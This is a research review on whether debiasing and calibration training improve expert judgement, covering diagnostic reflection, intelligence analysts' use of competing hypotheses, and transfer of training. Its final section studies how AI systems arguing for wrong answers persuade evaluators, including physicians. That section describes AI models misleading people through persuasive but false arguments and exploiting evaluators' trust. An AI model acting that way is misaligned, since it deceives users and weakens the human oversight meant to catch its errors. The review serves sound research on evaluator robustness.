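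Each resident spent two hours on written cases of either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. She worked through them by structured reflection, listed in tables the findings that distinguish one disease from another, and compared her tables with ones that four experts had filled in. A week later, in what looked like an unrelated study, she read several cases that already had diagnoses and judged how likely each diagnosis was. One of the cases was either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis. She then diagnosed six new cases, three resembling bowel disease and three resembling hepatitis, though all six patients had something else.

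Every resident had studied one of the two groups of diseases, so those who had studied diarrhoea and those who had studied jaundice served as comparisons for each other. Two experts scored each diagnosis from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right).

| Average score | After a misleading similar case | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Had studied that group of diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Had studied the other group | 0.24 | 0.36 |

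A misleading case reduced residents' accuracy by a third on diseases they had not studied, but hardly at all on diseases they had. After a misleading case, residents who had studied the relevant diseases scored significantly higher than those who had not (0.40 against 0.24, p = 0.004). Without a misleading case, studying them made no significant difference. Residents who had studied the relevant diseases also gave the misleading diagnosis half as often.

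This is good evidence that knowledge can protect against a bias, but it protected residents only on the diseases they had studied. A resident who learned to distinguish causes of jaundice was still vulnerable to the bias when diagnosing diarrhoea. The experiment also can't show whether the reflection mattered, because no group read the experts' tables without reflecting. Nobody prompted the residents to reflect when they made the final diagnoses, so the result is little evidence about whether a bedside checklist would work. Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, point out that earlier estimates had combined teaching tools with workplace tools, leaving the effect of the workplace tools unclear.

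Recent reviews are cautious about these methods. *Teaching common cognitive biases and associated errors in veterinary neurologic diagnosis* concludes that many current debiasing methods have little or no effect on diagnostic accuracy. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (2025) notes that most studies of how doctors think have used experiments or simulations.

### Intelligence analysts and competing explanations

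Intelligence agencies train their analysts in a form of considering the opposite. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits one's first idea. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. She rates how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), and removes items that don't distinguish between the explanations. Then she adds up only the negative ratings, and the explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first.

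Ignoring the positive ratings can produce odd results. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support explanation A and a fifth strongly contradicts it. For explanation B, one piece is slightly favourable, one is slightly unfavourable, and three are neutral. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so B ranks first. ACH also has no step for base rates, which the forecasting tournament's course recommended as the starting point.

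Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique (ACH) on 50 British analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, had half a day of ACH training before the test and had to use the technique. The others were trained afterwards. The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. If the characteristics are treated as independent, the probabilities are 46% for the Conda tribe, 31% for the Dengo, 15% for the Bango and 8% for the Acanda.

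| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the base rates | 12% | 52% |
| Conclusion matched their own earlier ratings | 64% | 100% |
| Total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |

Guessing would have picked the right tribe 25% of the time, so neither group did well. The differences in the last two rows could be chance (p = 0.13 and 0.14), but both favour the analysts without ACH. The matching figure for that group covers only the 16 analysts whose reasoning the researchers could follow.

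ACH's one clear benefit was that analysts who used it were much better at rating how useful each piece of evidence was (an average correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure, against 0.17 for analysts who did not use it). But the ACH analysts who rated evidence better did not give more accurate probabilities. Only 5 of the 25 relied solely on contradicting evidence, as their training required, and only one applied the rating scale consistently.

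A defender of ACH could object that the task suited it badly. The answer depended partly on base rates, and the analysts received a complete list of explanations, so ACH could not help them think of one they had missed. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on real ones, which are messier. That is reasonable as a point about weighing evidence, but it doesn't settle whether ACH helps analysts come up with explanations.

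Simple arithmetic helped far more than the training. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 100% cut the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%. Part of this reduction occurred because averaging cancels out extreme answers, which would reduce the error of random guesses too. Groups of two or three achieved most of the benefit of averaging.

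Other experiments are no more encouraging. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues ran an early test on a more realistic task. Dhami and colleagues report that in the version published in 2008, which had 24 participants, ACH reduced confirmation bias only among people without experience of analysis, partly because the experienced people had shown less bias to begin with. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020), Karvetski and Mandel tested ACH on 227 people using evidence from sources of varying reliability. A later review of six experiments, including these, found little or no overall benefit and possible harm. One of the two reviewers had helped run several of the experiments, so he was not neutral, but no large trial has found otherwise.

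Analysts may not have much of the bias that ACH is meant to remove. Among 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, 66% weighed evidence for and against each explanation without being told to, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. Warning everyone about a fault that most of them don't have can do harm, as it did in the Hubbard course.

### What explains the mixed record?

Some of what looks like bias is probably missing knowledge. A doctor who has never learned which finding separates two diseases can't discover it by reflecting. O'Sullivan and Schofield dispute this explanation for their own trial, saying its cases needed no advanced knowledge. But 73 of their 74 participants got the base-rate case wrong, which suggests they didn't know how to do the calculation. In the Swedish study, 77% of professional judges and 62% of lay judges gave the conviction no weight, a difference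 of 15 points, while writing reasons changed either group's percentage by at most 3 points. Professional and lay judges differ in more than legal training, but the comparison fits the Brazilian result.

Different errors may also need different remedies. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* argues that fairly simple measures, such as a delay or another reference point, can reduce anchoring, but that confirmation bias often requires more demanding ones. This would help explain why writing down two reasons worked on public employees' ratings, while a whole worksheet did not improve analysts' conclusions.

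Doctors who reflect on a case also spend longer on it, and the extra time alone may improve their diagnoses. A comparison with first impressions therefore can't show that the reflection procedure itself helped. A fair test would give both groups the same amount of time. The SLOW checklist may have failed because people spent too little time on it. Those who used it took less than two minutes longer over all ten cases, and O'Sullivan and Schofield suspect that some just clicked through it.

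Professionals who never learn how their judgements turned out also can't tell whether a method is helping them, and their impression of it may be wrong, as the SLOW interviews suggest. Organisations have the same problem. A US government manual from 2009 describes ACH as highly effective when there is a lot of data, but cites no evidence. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* reports that experts have called for doctors to get systematic feedback on their diagnoses, but that doctors have little incentive to use it.

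Finally, researchers often choose cases in which the first guess is likely to be wrong. This makes errors easier to study, but it can make a prompt look more useful than it would be in ordinary work. Let p be the share of first verdicts that are right, a the share of wrong verdicts that the prompt corrects, and b the share of right verdicts that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × a − p × b

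Participants in the SLOW trial got about 30% of cases right. If a prompt corrected 20% of wrong diagnoses and changed 10% of right ones to wrong, accuracy on such cases would rise by 11 percentage points. But Mamede and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 to 15% of real diagnoses are wrong. For a doctor who is right 85% of the time, the same prompt would lower accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. To break even in ordinary practice, it would have to correct wrong diagnoses at about six to nine times the rate at which it made right ones wrong.

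An evaluator who is usually right should use the consider-the-opposite prompt only when she has a particular reason to doubt herself, such as a diagnosis that closely resembles one she made the day before.

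## Do the gains carry over to other subjects and tasks?

The Brazilian residents' training protected them only on the diseases they had studied, but calibration exercises are meant to carry over to other subjects. Trainees in the Hubbard course practice on questions about planets and Shakespeare, and are supposed to apply the lesson to estimates at work.

Training can carry over in three ways. It can transfer to another subject, as when a referee who practised on general knowledge becomes better calibrated about drug trials. It can transfer to another response format, as when practice on true/false questions improves her 90% confidence intervals. Or it can transfer to a later, real decision, as when she applies the training to a manuscript a month after the course, though nobody mentions bias or asks her for a probability. Employers pay for training to get this last kind of transfer, which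 researchers have studied least.

### From general knowledge to other subjects

*I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It* (Bornstein and Zickafoose, 1999) tested whether feedback on a quiz would make eyewitnesses less overconfident. In the second experiment, 96 students watched a film clip of about three minutes and then answered 50 general-knowledge questions, giving their confidence in each answer. Two days later they answered 50 questions about the clip. Just before this second test, some read that they had been overconfident on the quiz. Others read that most people are overconfident but that their own answers had not been marked. The rest read nothing about overconfidence.

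| What students read | Average confidence about the clip | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about overconfidence | 69% | 17 points |
| Most people are overconfident | 58% | 10 points |
| You were overconfident | 54% | 2 points |

Each message lowered students' confidence, and the difference between their effects could be due to chance. Neither message affected how many questions students got right or how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The effect of a sentence or two of feedback therefore carried over to a new subject, but it made students less sure of their right and wrong answers alike.

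Bornstein and Zickafoose also report that calibration did not improve, which is odd because overconfidence fell by 11 points. Their calibration scores averaged about 0.26, where 0 is perfect. A score that high implies a typical gap of about 50 points between confidence and hit rate, far larger than their other figures suggest. Because 0.26 is about the size of a Brier score that counts the error once, Bornstein and Zickafoose may have calculated the wrong quantity.

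Their results hint at a general skill that training might improve, although the feedback didn't improve it. Students whose confidence was a better guide to their accuracy on the quiz also did slightly better in this respect on the eyewitness questions (correlations of 0.16 and 0.24 in the two experiments).

Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) tested whether calibration training on general knowledge carries over to people's own field in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*. They asked 54 students and recent graduates of a petroleum school in Adelaide for ranges that would contain the true value with 80% probability. After 30 general-knowledge questions, 25 of the participants received a document by email that showed how often their ranges had contained the answer, compared them with the others, and advised them to give wider ranges. Everyone then answered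 20 more general-knowledge questions and 20 about petroleum engineering, such as how many times stiffer a sandstone is than coal.

Before the feedback, the trained group's ranges contained the true value 42% of the time. Afterwards, they contained it about 60% of the time on general knowledge but only 50% on petroleum engineering. The untrained group scored around 50% on all three tests. The trained group did better on petroleum questions than on its own first test (p = 0.02), but no better than the untrained group (p = 0.87). The comparison with the untrained group is more reliable because the trained group started slightly lower, perhaps by chance, in which case its score would have tended to rise even without feedback.

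Babadimas and colleagues suggest that trainees did not recognise the petroleum questions as the same kind of problem. Psychologists have often found that people who have just learned the solution to one puzzle fail to use it on another with the same structure but a different story. But the experiment did not test this explanation directly, for example by reminding some participants to use what they had learned. If the explanation is right, it is discouraging. The petroleum questions asked for ranges in exactly the same way and came soon after the feedback, whereas a referee deciding whether to recommend a paper gets far fewer cues that the training applies.

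The study is too small to settle the question, and its groups were not well matched. In the untrained group, 72% had already taken a course that covered calibration, compared with 40% in the trained group. The researchers also moved two people into the untrained group after they failed a quiz about the feedback.

Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) report a more hopeful result in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*. In their study, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of practice with an app that was not about football modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores. However, the researchers estimated these effects by matching, which means they sorted students into broad categories by their measured characteristics and compared students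 in the same category who had trained differently. This method can't account for unmeasured differences, such as how much a student cared about the tournament. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

Martin and Mandel also wanted cheap feedback training that would work for any subject. Their training did not improve calibration in two experiments, the first with 610 people and the second with 871. The app may be better designed, but the larger experiments deserve more weight until someone repeats the football study with random assignment.

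The newest evidence concerns a different error, confirmation bias. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a 40-minute training session given to 56 experts who had contributed to a European country's national risk assessment, and to 116 students. The session consisted of a short lecture on biases and a group exercise. Before and after it, participants chose how to test hypotheses, some about risks such as floods and terrorism and others about everyday matters. For instance, if a cake turned out well with honey instead of sugar, baking it again without the honey is a better test of whether the honey helped than repeating the recipe. The session reduced confirmation bias about equally on both sets of questions, and about equally among experts and students.

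Everyone in this experiment had the training, so practice could explain some of the gain. In Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020), *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*, untrained people also did somewhat better the second time they took a test of this sort. The risk analysts also took their second test on the same day, knowing what it was about. Their result suggests that experts can apply a lesson about bias to their own subject just after hearing it, but it can't show whether they would do so in the next risk assessment, five years later.

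### From one way of answering to another

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that the gains from 11 sessions of practice with two-choice questions carried over modestly to several related probability tasks and not at all to two others. The gains from their shorter, three-session course were limited in the same way, so the extra 1,600 questions did not make the gains carry over more widely.

Practising a variety of tasks may matter more than the amount of practice. Babadimas and colleagues cite experiments that Adams and Adams published in 1961, in which people trained on several different tasks. The participants became better calibrated even on a task they had not practised, though they improved less on it than on the practised tasks. The intelligence analysts who took the Hubbard course practised both true/false questions and interval estimates, yet Kelly and Mandel found that improvement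 on one was not associated with improvement on the other.

Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein suggest in *Categorical Confidence* why transfer between formats is so uneven. Few methods have reduced overconfidence, and those that have may only have told people which way to move their numbers. "Say 70% when you feel like saying 90%" is easy to follow on a quiz. For an interval, the trainee has to translate that into "make the range wider", and how much wider depends on the quantity. Many evaluators give no number at all, so a referee who has learned to say 70% must still work out what that means when choosing between "accept" and "minor revisions".

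### A decision nobody announced as a test

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) reports the best test of transfer to real decisions. A business school near Paris offered its graduate students free training in managerial decision-making, and nearly all of them signed up. The training was an 80- to 100-minute detective game about a missing neighbour. Players had to make decisions that tempted them to look only for evidence for their first idea. At the end of each level, experts explained the biases and how to counter them. Players then saw how biased their decisions had been and practised on new problems.

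Either before or after playing, each student also solved a business case in an ordinary class. Different teachers gave the case, it was not on the syllabus, and nobody connected it with the game. Students had to decide whether a racing team should enter a race or withdraw at a considerable cost. The prize money favoured racing, but the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold weather. Students could discover this only by comparing two graphs, one of races with engine failures and one of races without. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

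Among the 290 students who did not already know the case, 72.2% of those who had not yet played the training game chose to race, which was the inferior option, compared with 58.8% of those who had played it (p = 0.022). The odds of racing were 45% lower after training, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 8% to 67%. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally reported that trained students were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option. Its current abstract gives 19%, which is the relative reduction from 72.2% to 58.8%.

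The odds ratio is equivalent to about a third of a standard deviation, which is smaller than the effect the same kind of game has on questionnaires. After the case, 225 of the students also filled in questionnaires on two other biases the game covered, and the trained students did better by 0.50 and 0.63 standard deviations. In the laboratory experiment by Yoon and colleagues, people who had just played a similar game beat an untrained group by more than 1.2 standard deviations on problems with the same structure as those they had seen before the game. The benefit seems to be smaller when the test is less like the training.

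Students chose their own sessions rather than being randomly assigned, and keener or more careful students may have chosen early ones. The trained group scored slightly higher on a test of whether people check their intuitive answers, but the effect remained after Sellier and colleagues controlled for this and for grades. They also compared only students who had played within three days before or after the case, who should have been similar. The gap was larger in this group, where 48% of trained students and 73% of untrained students chose to race, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole result.

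It is less clear what the students learned. Trained students wrote down fewer reasons for racing than untrained ones (an average of 1.45 versus 2.07), but not significantly more reasons against it (1.23 versus 1.08). They also did not pay more attention to the temperature, the one fact that settled the case. If they had learned to look for contrary evidence, they would probably have found it more often. They seem instead to have been less inclined to build a case for racing, the tempting option.

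The right answer, withdrawing from the race, was also the cautious one, so training may have only made students more conservative. Sellier and colleagues considered this possibility. Trained students were about 4 percentage points less confident in their decisions, but most of the training effect remained after adjusting for confidence. That doesn't rule this explanation out, because someone can be very confident that withdrawing is the safer course. The experiment needed a second case in which the data favoured racing to test it.

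Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, make a related criticism. The game defines confirmation bias narrowly, as testing a hypothesis by looking for instances that fit it. Students may therefore have learned a "trick" for problems that present them with a hypothesis, without becoming any less inclined to favour what they already believe. This is a fair theoretical point, but a trick that works on an unannounced, new kind of problem would still justify spending an afternoon on the game. Korteling and colleagues also call the effect insubstantial because it appeared in only 19% of students. This misreads the figure, which is the relative reduction in wrong choices. Nobody can tell which students would have chosen differently without the game.

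Nobody seems to have published a replication of the experiment, successful or failed. Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that tested whether debiasing training changes behaviour outside the training setting, and only this one met their standard. A single unrandomised result with p = 0.022 is weak evidence for basing a training programme on it.

### How long do the gains last?

Sellier and colleagues report that the game's effect did not fade. They found no significant difference between students who had played up to 11 days before the case and those who had played 43 to 52 days before. But a finer breakdown of their published percentages is less reassuring.

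| When students played the game | Students | Chose to race |
|---|---|---|
| Not before the case | 108 | 72% |
| Up to 3 days before | 50 | 48% |
| 4 to 11 days before | 75 | 63% |
| 43 to 52 days before | 57 | 63% |

Students who had played in the previous three days showed most of the benefit. The other 132 trained students raced 9 percentage points less often than untrained ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The apparent fading of the benefit over time could also be chance (p = 0.07). The figure for the longest delay is especially hard to interpret because most of the untrained students in that comparison must have come from other classes. The sessions ran for only 20 days, so by the time the students with the longest delay took the case, every classmate who had attended a session was already trained.

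The gains lasted longer in laboratory studies. Korteling and colleagues found 12 studies that had retested people at least two weeks after training, nearly all of them using games or videos. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports the original tests of the detective game and a sequel. Players were still less biased eight weeks after the first game and 12 weeks after the second. Three of the four studies that varied the number of sessions found that playing twice worked better than playing once.

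Other results in the review are weaker. In one experiment, three games chosen because they had outperformed a training video in an earlier test did no better than the video after 12 weeks. In another, the effects of a game or a slideshow alone faded significantly within four weeks, and only the combination remained effective. People who had watched an unrelated video were also less biased when retested after eight weeks, so some of the lasting improvement in such studies comes from retaking the test.

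Only one of the 17 experiments in the review measured overconfidence, and it found no lasting improvement four weeks after training. The evidence on calibration itself is older and mixed. The few trainees who returned to Lichtenstein and Fischhoff months later were still well calibrated. In Adelaide, participants who had previously taken a course covering calibration were no better calibrated than those who had not. The tournament course's effect lasted a forecasting year, but the forecasters were practising throughout.

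These results suggest that people retain what they learn when they keep using it. An employer would do better to repeat a short exercise every few months, using questions from the evaluators' own work, than to buy one long course.

### Which part of the training travels best?

Lower confidence carries over to other subjects and tasks more readily than the other gains. It carried over from a quiz to eyewitness memory when people were given two sentences of instructions, and the Hubbard course produced it in two response formats. People can lower their confidence without recognizing a familiar problem or knowing the subject, so they do it whether or not they were overconfident.

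It is possible to work out roughly who benefits. Suppose an evaluator is overconfident by g on all her judgements, and training lowers her confidence by s without changing her answers. Then

reliability penalty before training = 2g²

reliability penalty after training = 2(g − s)²

The training improves calibration only if it lowers a person's confidence by less than twice their overconfidence. Bornstein and Zickafoose's messages lowered average confidence by 13 points, which would improve the calibration of anyone more than 6.5 points overconfident and worsen everyone else's. The students benefited because they were 17 points overconfident. The tournament's untrained forecasters were only about 4 points overconfident when working alone, so their penalty for miscalibration would have risen from 0.004 to 0.015. For someone already 10 points underconfident, as the Canadian analysts seem to have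 been on true/false questions, it would rise from 0.02 to 0.11. An organisation should therefore measure its evaluators' calibration on their own subject before telling them to be less sure.

The habit of checking alternatives has carried over to a different task once, from a detective game to a business case, and even there the students did not list significantly more objections. Like the consider-the-opposite prompt, this habit can do harm when first verdicts are usually right. An evaluator who has learned only to distrust attractive conclusions will reject sound papers with striking results.

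Using base rates takes a rule and a number. The rule is to ask how often such things happen in similar cases, and it applies to any subject. Trained forecasters did better in all four tournament years on questions ranging across world politics, although their course also taught much else. One experiment in Korteling and colleagues' review also gives the rule some support. Training that encouraged people to see analogies between different situations still improved their combined score on four statistical errors, including neglect of base rates, after four weeks. It addresses the problem that Babadimas and colleagues suspected in Adelaide by giving people practice in recognising that a new problem has a familiar structure.

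A base rate learned in one field does not carry over to another. Suppose a referee has learned that 40% of the findings in her own field replicate, and she then judges papers in a field where 80% do. If she gives every paper a 40% chance, her expected Brier score is 0.64, compared with 0.32 for the right base rate and 0.50 for a beginner who says 50%. She would be using the method as taught, but with more confidence and worse results than the beginner. An evaluator who moves to a new subject should therefore still ask for the base rate, but look it up again for that subject.

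## Why might trained judgement fail against an AI that argues for a wrong answer?

Researchers have mostly tested calibration training and consider-the-opposite on questions where nobody was arguing for the wrong answer. An AI system that argues for a wrong answer may give the evaluator reasons and evidence for it and reply to every objection she raises. Experiments have measured how often such arguments succeed, but few have tested whether trained evaluators resist them better, so much of the case that training would fail is inference.

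### How often do arguments for wrong answers succeed?

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI persuader with people who earned a bonus for persuading. The researchers gave 888 people ten two-choice questions, including trivia and forecasts, and rewarded right answers. A fifth worked alone. The others chatted about each question with either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

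| Result | Claude | Paid humans |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz takers who chose the answer argued for, when it was right | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Quiz takers who chose the answer argued for, when it was wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Change in accuracy from arguments for right answers | +12.2 points | +7.8 points |
| Change in accuracy from arguments for wrong answers | −15.1 points | −7.8 points |

People working alone were wrong about 30% of the time, so many who chose the wrong answer would have done so anyway. The 15-point drop in accuracy is therefore a better measure of the harm than the share who chose the wrong answer. Correct arguments moved quiz takers more than incorrect ones did, but this difference was smaller with Claude, which was more persuasive than the human persuaders by 3 points when arguing for right answers and by 10 points when arguing for wrong ones.

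*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and people, and results varied widely between studies. For an evaluator, being able to tell the AI's good arguments from its bad ones matters more than whether AI is more persuasive than people overall.

Research on political persuasion suggests that it is difficult to resist an AI that argues for a wrong answer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who each discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Whatever made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. On average, 16.0% of their factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 29.7% in the most persuasive set-ups. The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product,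 since conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. Listeners' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Knowing more about the issue reduced AI's lead over human persuaders only slightly, from 7.0 to 5.4 points. These experiments show that listeners failed to filter out false claims. They don't show that listeners reached false conclusions, because they measured opinions, which have no right answer.

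*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions that do have right answers. American students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. In the first experiment, the last discussion was about a question the student had been very unsure of. The model changed students' minds 82% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 76% when it argued for the right one, so the students showed no discernment. They did better on questions they had felt sure about. Across the first two experiments, when the first discussion began with a disagreement, the model persuaded the student 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong.

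Wrong answers from an AI can sway experts too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then saw an AI system's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 35% of the time, even though the AI was not trying to mislead anyone.

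*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Physicians whose ChatGPT recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

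### The same skill, with more wrong arguments

A simple model shows how an evaluator's calibration can collapse without any loss of skill. Suppose she finds 90% of correct arguments convincing, and 80% of wrong ones. If q is the share of all the arguments she reads that are correct, then

share of convincing arguments that are correct = 0.9q / [0.9q + 0.8(1 − q)]

If an evaluator is convinced by 90% of correct arguments and 80% of wrong ones, the share of convincing arguments that are correct depends on the set she is judging. When 80% of all the arguments are correct, that share is 0.72/0.88, or 82%. With good feedback, she will learn to report 82% confidence whenever an argument convinces her. If she then moves to a set in which only half the arguments are correct, the share falls to 0.45/0.85, or 53%.

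| Correct arguments | Correct among those that convince her | Her stated confidence | Overconfidence | Brier score on the claims she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 82% | 0 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 53% | 82% | 29 points | 0.67 |
| 50% | 53% | 53% | 0 | 0.50 |

In the second row she scores worse than someone who says 50% about everything. Lowering her confidence to 53% restores her calibration, but she then gives the same 53% to every argument that convinces her, so nobody can tell from her ratings which ones are sound.

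Her original 82% was high almost entirely because most of the arguments she was given were correct. Any argument in the first set had an 80% chance of being correct before she read it, and finding it convincing raised that chance by only two percentage points. To be right 82% of the time in the second set, she would have to find only 20% of the wrong arguments convincing.

The 90% and 80% are invented, but physicians have shown similarly weak discernment. Chanda and colleagues asked them whether each source supported the AI's answer. When physicians thought at least one source did, those who had been wrong switched to a right AI answer 77% of the time, and those who had been right switched to a wrong one 65% of the time. If those two situations were equally common, only 54% of the switches would be improvements. When physicians thought no source supported the AI, the rates were 34% and 8%,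 and 81% of the switches would be improvements under the same assumption. The 65% comes from only 23 decisions, and physicians who were already leaning towards the AI's answer may have been more likely to see support for it.

Wrong arguments can also become more convincing without becoming more common. Suppose an evaluator finds 90% of correct arguments convincing, but only 30% of ordinary errors. If 80% of the arguments she sees are correct, then 92% of those that convince her are correct. If the errors she sees were instead selected because they convince people, and she finds 80% of them convincing, that 92% falls to 82%, even though the AI is wrong no more often than before. If half the arguments are also wrong, it falls to 53%.

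### Feedback from ordinary errors can mislead

Calibration feedback summarises past cases, so it helps only if future cases resemble them. The evaluator learned to say 82%, which was accurate for the first set of arguments. More practice on that set would have made her more confident in the figure, and she might not be able to tell from any individual argument that the mix of arguments had changed.

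Jones and colleagues measured something close to this in their third experiment. Students discussed four questions with GPT-4.5, which was right about either all four or none. Some students learned the right answer after each discussion. On a fifth question, which they had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%, the model always argued for the wrong answer.

| Model's record on the first four questions | Persuaded on the fifth, with feedback | Persuaded on the fifth, without feedback |
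|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Feedback protected students from a model with a bad record, but accurate feedback about a good record made far more of them willing to abandon a right answer. With roughly 40 to 60 students in each group, the difference between 67% and 38% is unlikely to be due to chance. The effect was smaller in the first two experiments, probably because students were unsure about the last question and a model with a good record persuaded at least 90% of them with or without feedback.

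*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar experiment on 27 radiologists, who read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. All the radiologists saw the ten right suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much that good start contributed to their errors. Later evidence may not quickly correct misplaced trust in an AI, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

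Feedback can also teach people to rely on signs of quality that later mislead them. In the dermatology study, the AI was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians rating an answer saw a supporting source, and 66% of the time otherwise. A physician who learned this would be right to trust supported answers in general, but poorly prepared for a wrong answer that seemed to have support. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a small study of specialised evaluators, found that they relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations. These may be reasonable signs of care in a colleague's report, but an AI system can produce them whether or not its answer is right.

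### Lower confidence may mean more deference

When an evaluator disagrees with an adviser, she weighs her own confidence against the adviser's. Suppose she is 80% sure of a right answer and the AI gives 75% confidence in a wrong one. She will probably keep her answer. If a calibration course has taught her to say 65%, she may switch. Such courses tend to lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike, so they could make her more likely to accept bad advice as well as good.

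The evidence for this is indirect. Jones and colleagues found that the less confident students were in their first answer, the more often the model persuaded them. But less confident students usually also know less about the question, which could explain the result.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, came closer to a direct test. They asked 117 members of the public to predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. About half first practised with feedback on their calibration. Everyone then made a prediction, saw a simple statistical model's prediction and its confidence, and made a final choice.

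Feedback improved people's calibration and their accuracy, both before and after they saw the model's advice. It also made them more likely to follow whichever was more confident, themselves or the model. As a result, they rejected good advice less often than the untrained group, but accepted bad advice about as often. When the model was confidently wrong, or right but unsure, they made more errors than the untrained group. The model gave only a prediction and a percentage, and its confidence was justified on average. An AI that argues for a wrong answer would probably sound confident much more often than its accuracy warranted.

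Deferring can improve accuracy. The students in Sieck and Arkes's experiment did better when feedback led them to rely on an equation that was more accurate than they were. The dermatology physicians also gained from changing their minds, mainly because the AI was usually right when only one of them was. The AI was right and the physician initially wrong in 171 decisions, while the reverse was true in only 48. The physicians corrected their answer in 110 of the 171 and switched to a wrong one in 17 of the 48. If the two totals had been reversed, physicians who switched at the same rates would have corrected about 31 answers and switched to a wrong one about 61 times.

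None of these experiments first lowered evaluators' confidence and then had a persuasive AI argue for wrong answers. The claim that calibration training would make people defer more to such an AI is therefore still a prediction.

### Objections the evaluator does not have

Errors that survive because they convince people are likely to be ones that few people can readily object to, so an expert who considers the opposite may find no fault. She may learn as little from this as a newcomer to the field would, but she will be confident, as a specialist, that she would have noticed a problem.

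An AI's arguments may sway people even on subjects they know well. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of the plausibility of answers to commonsense questions about everyday matters. AI-written reasons for or against an answer shifted the ratings.

Evaluators may also apply the consider-the-opposite prompt to the wrong belief. Suppose an evaluator correctly judges that a proof fails, then reads an AI's argument that it is valid. If she asks herself why her first judgement might be wrong, the AI has supplied the reasons. She needs to ask why the AI might be wrong, which is harder if it has already answered the objections she knows.

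Ma and colleagues tested a prompt of this kind in a separate experiment with 241 people. Participants named features of the profile that pointed to the other answer, and the most likely reason their prediction might be wrong. They were more accurate and better calibrated than a control group, though they found the exercise demanding. But they had no AI adviser, so the result doesn't show whether the prompt would help against one.

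Some evidence suggests that training might help. Jones and colleagues found that students who reported enjoying effortful thinking were the best at resisting persuasion. If the habit of thinking hard protects people, training might strengthen it. But students who enjoy thinking may also know more physics, and nobody in the experiment received any training.

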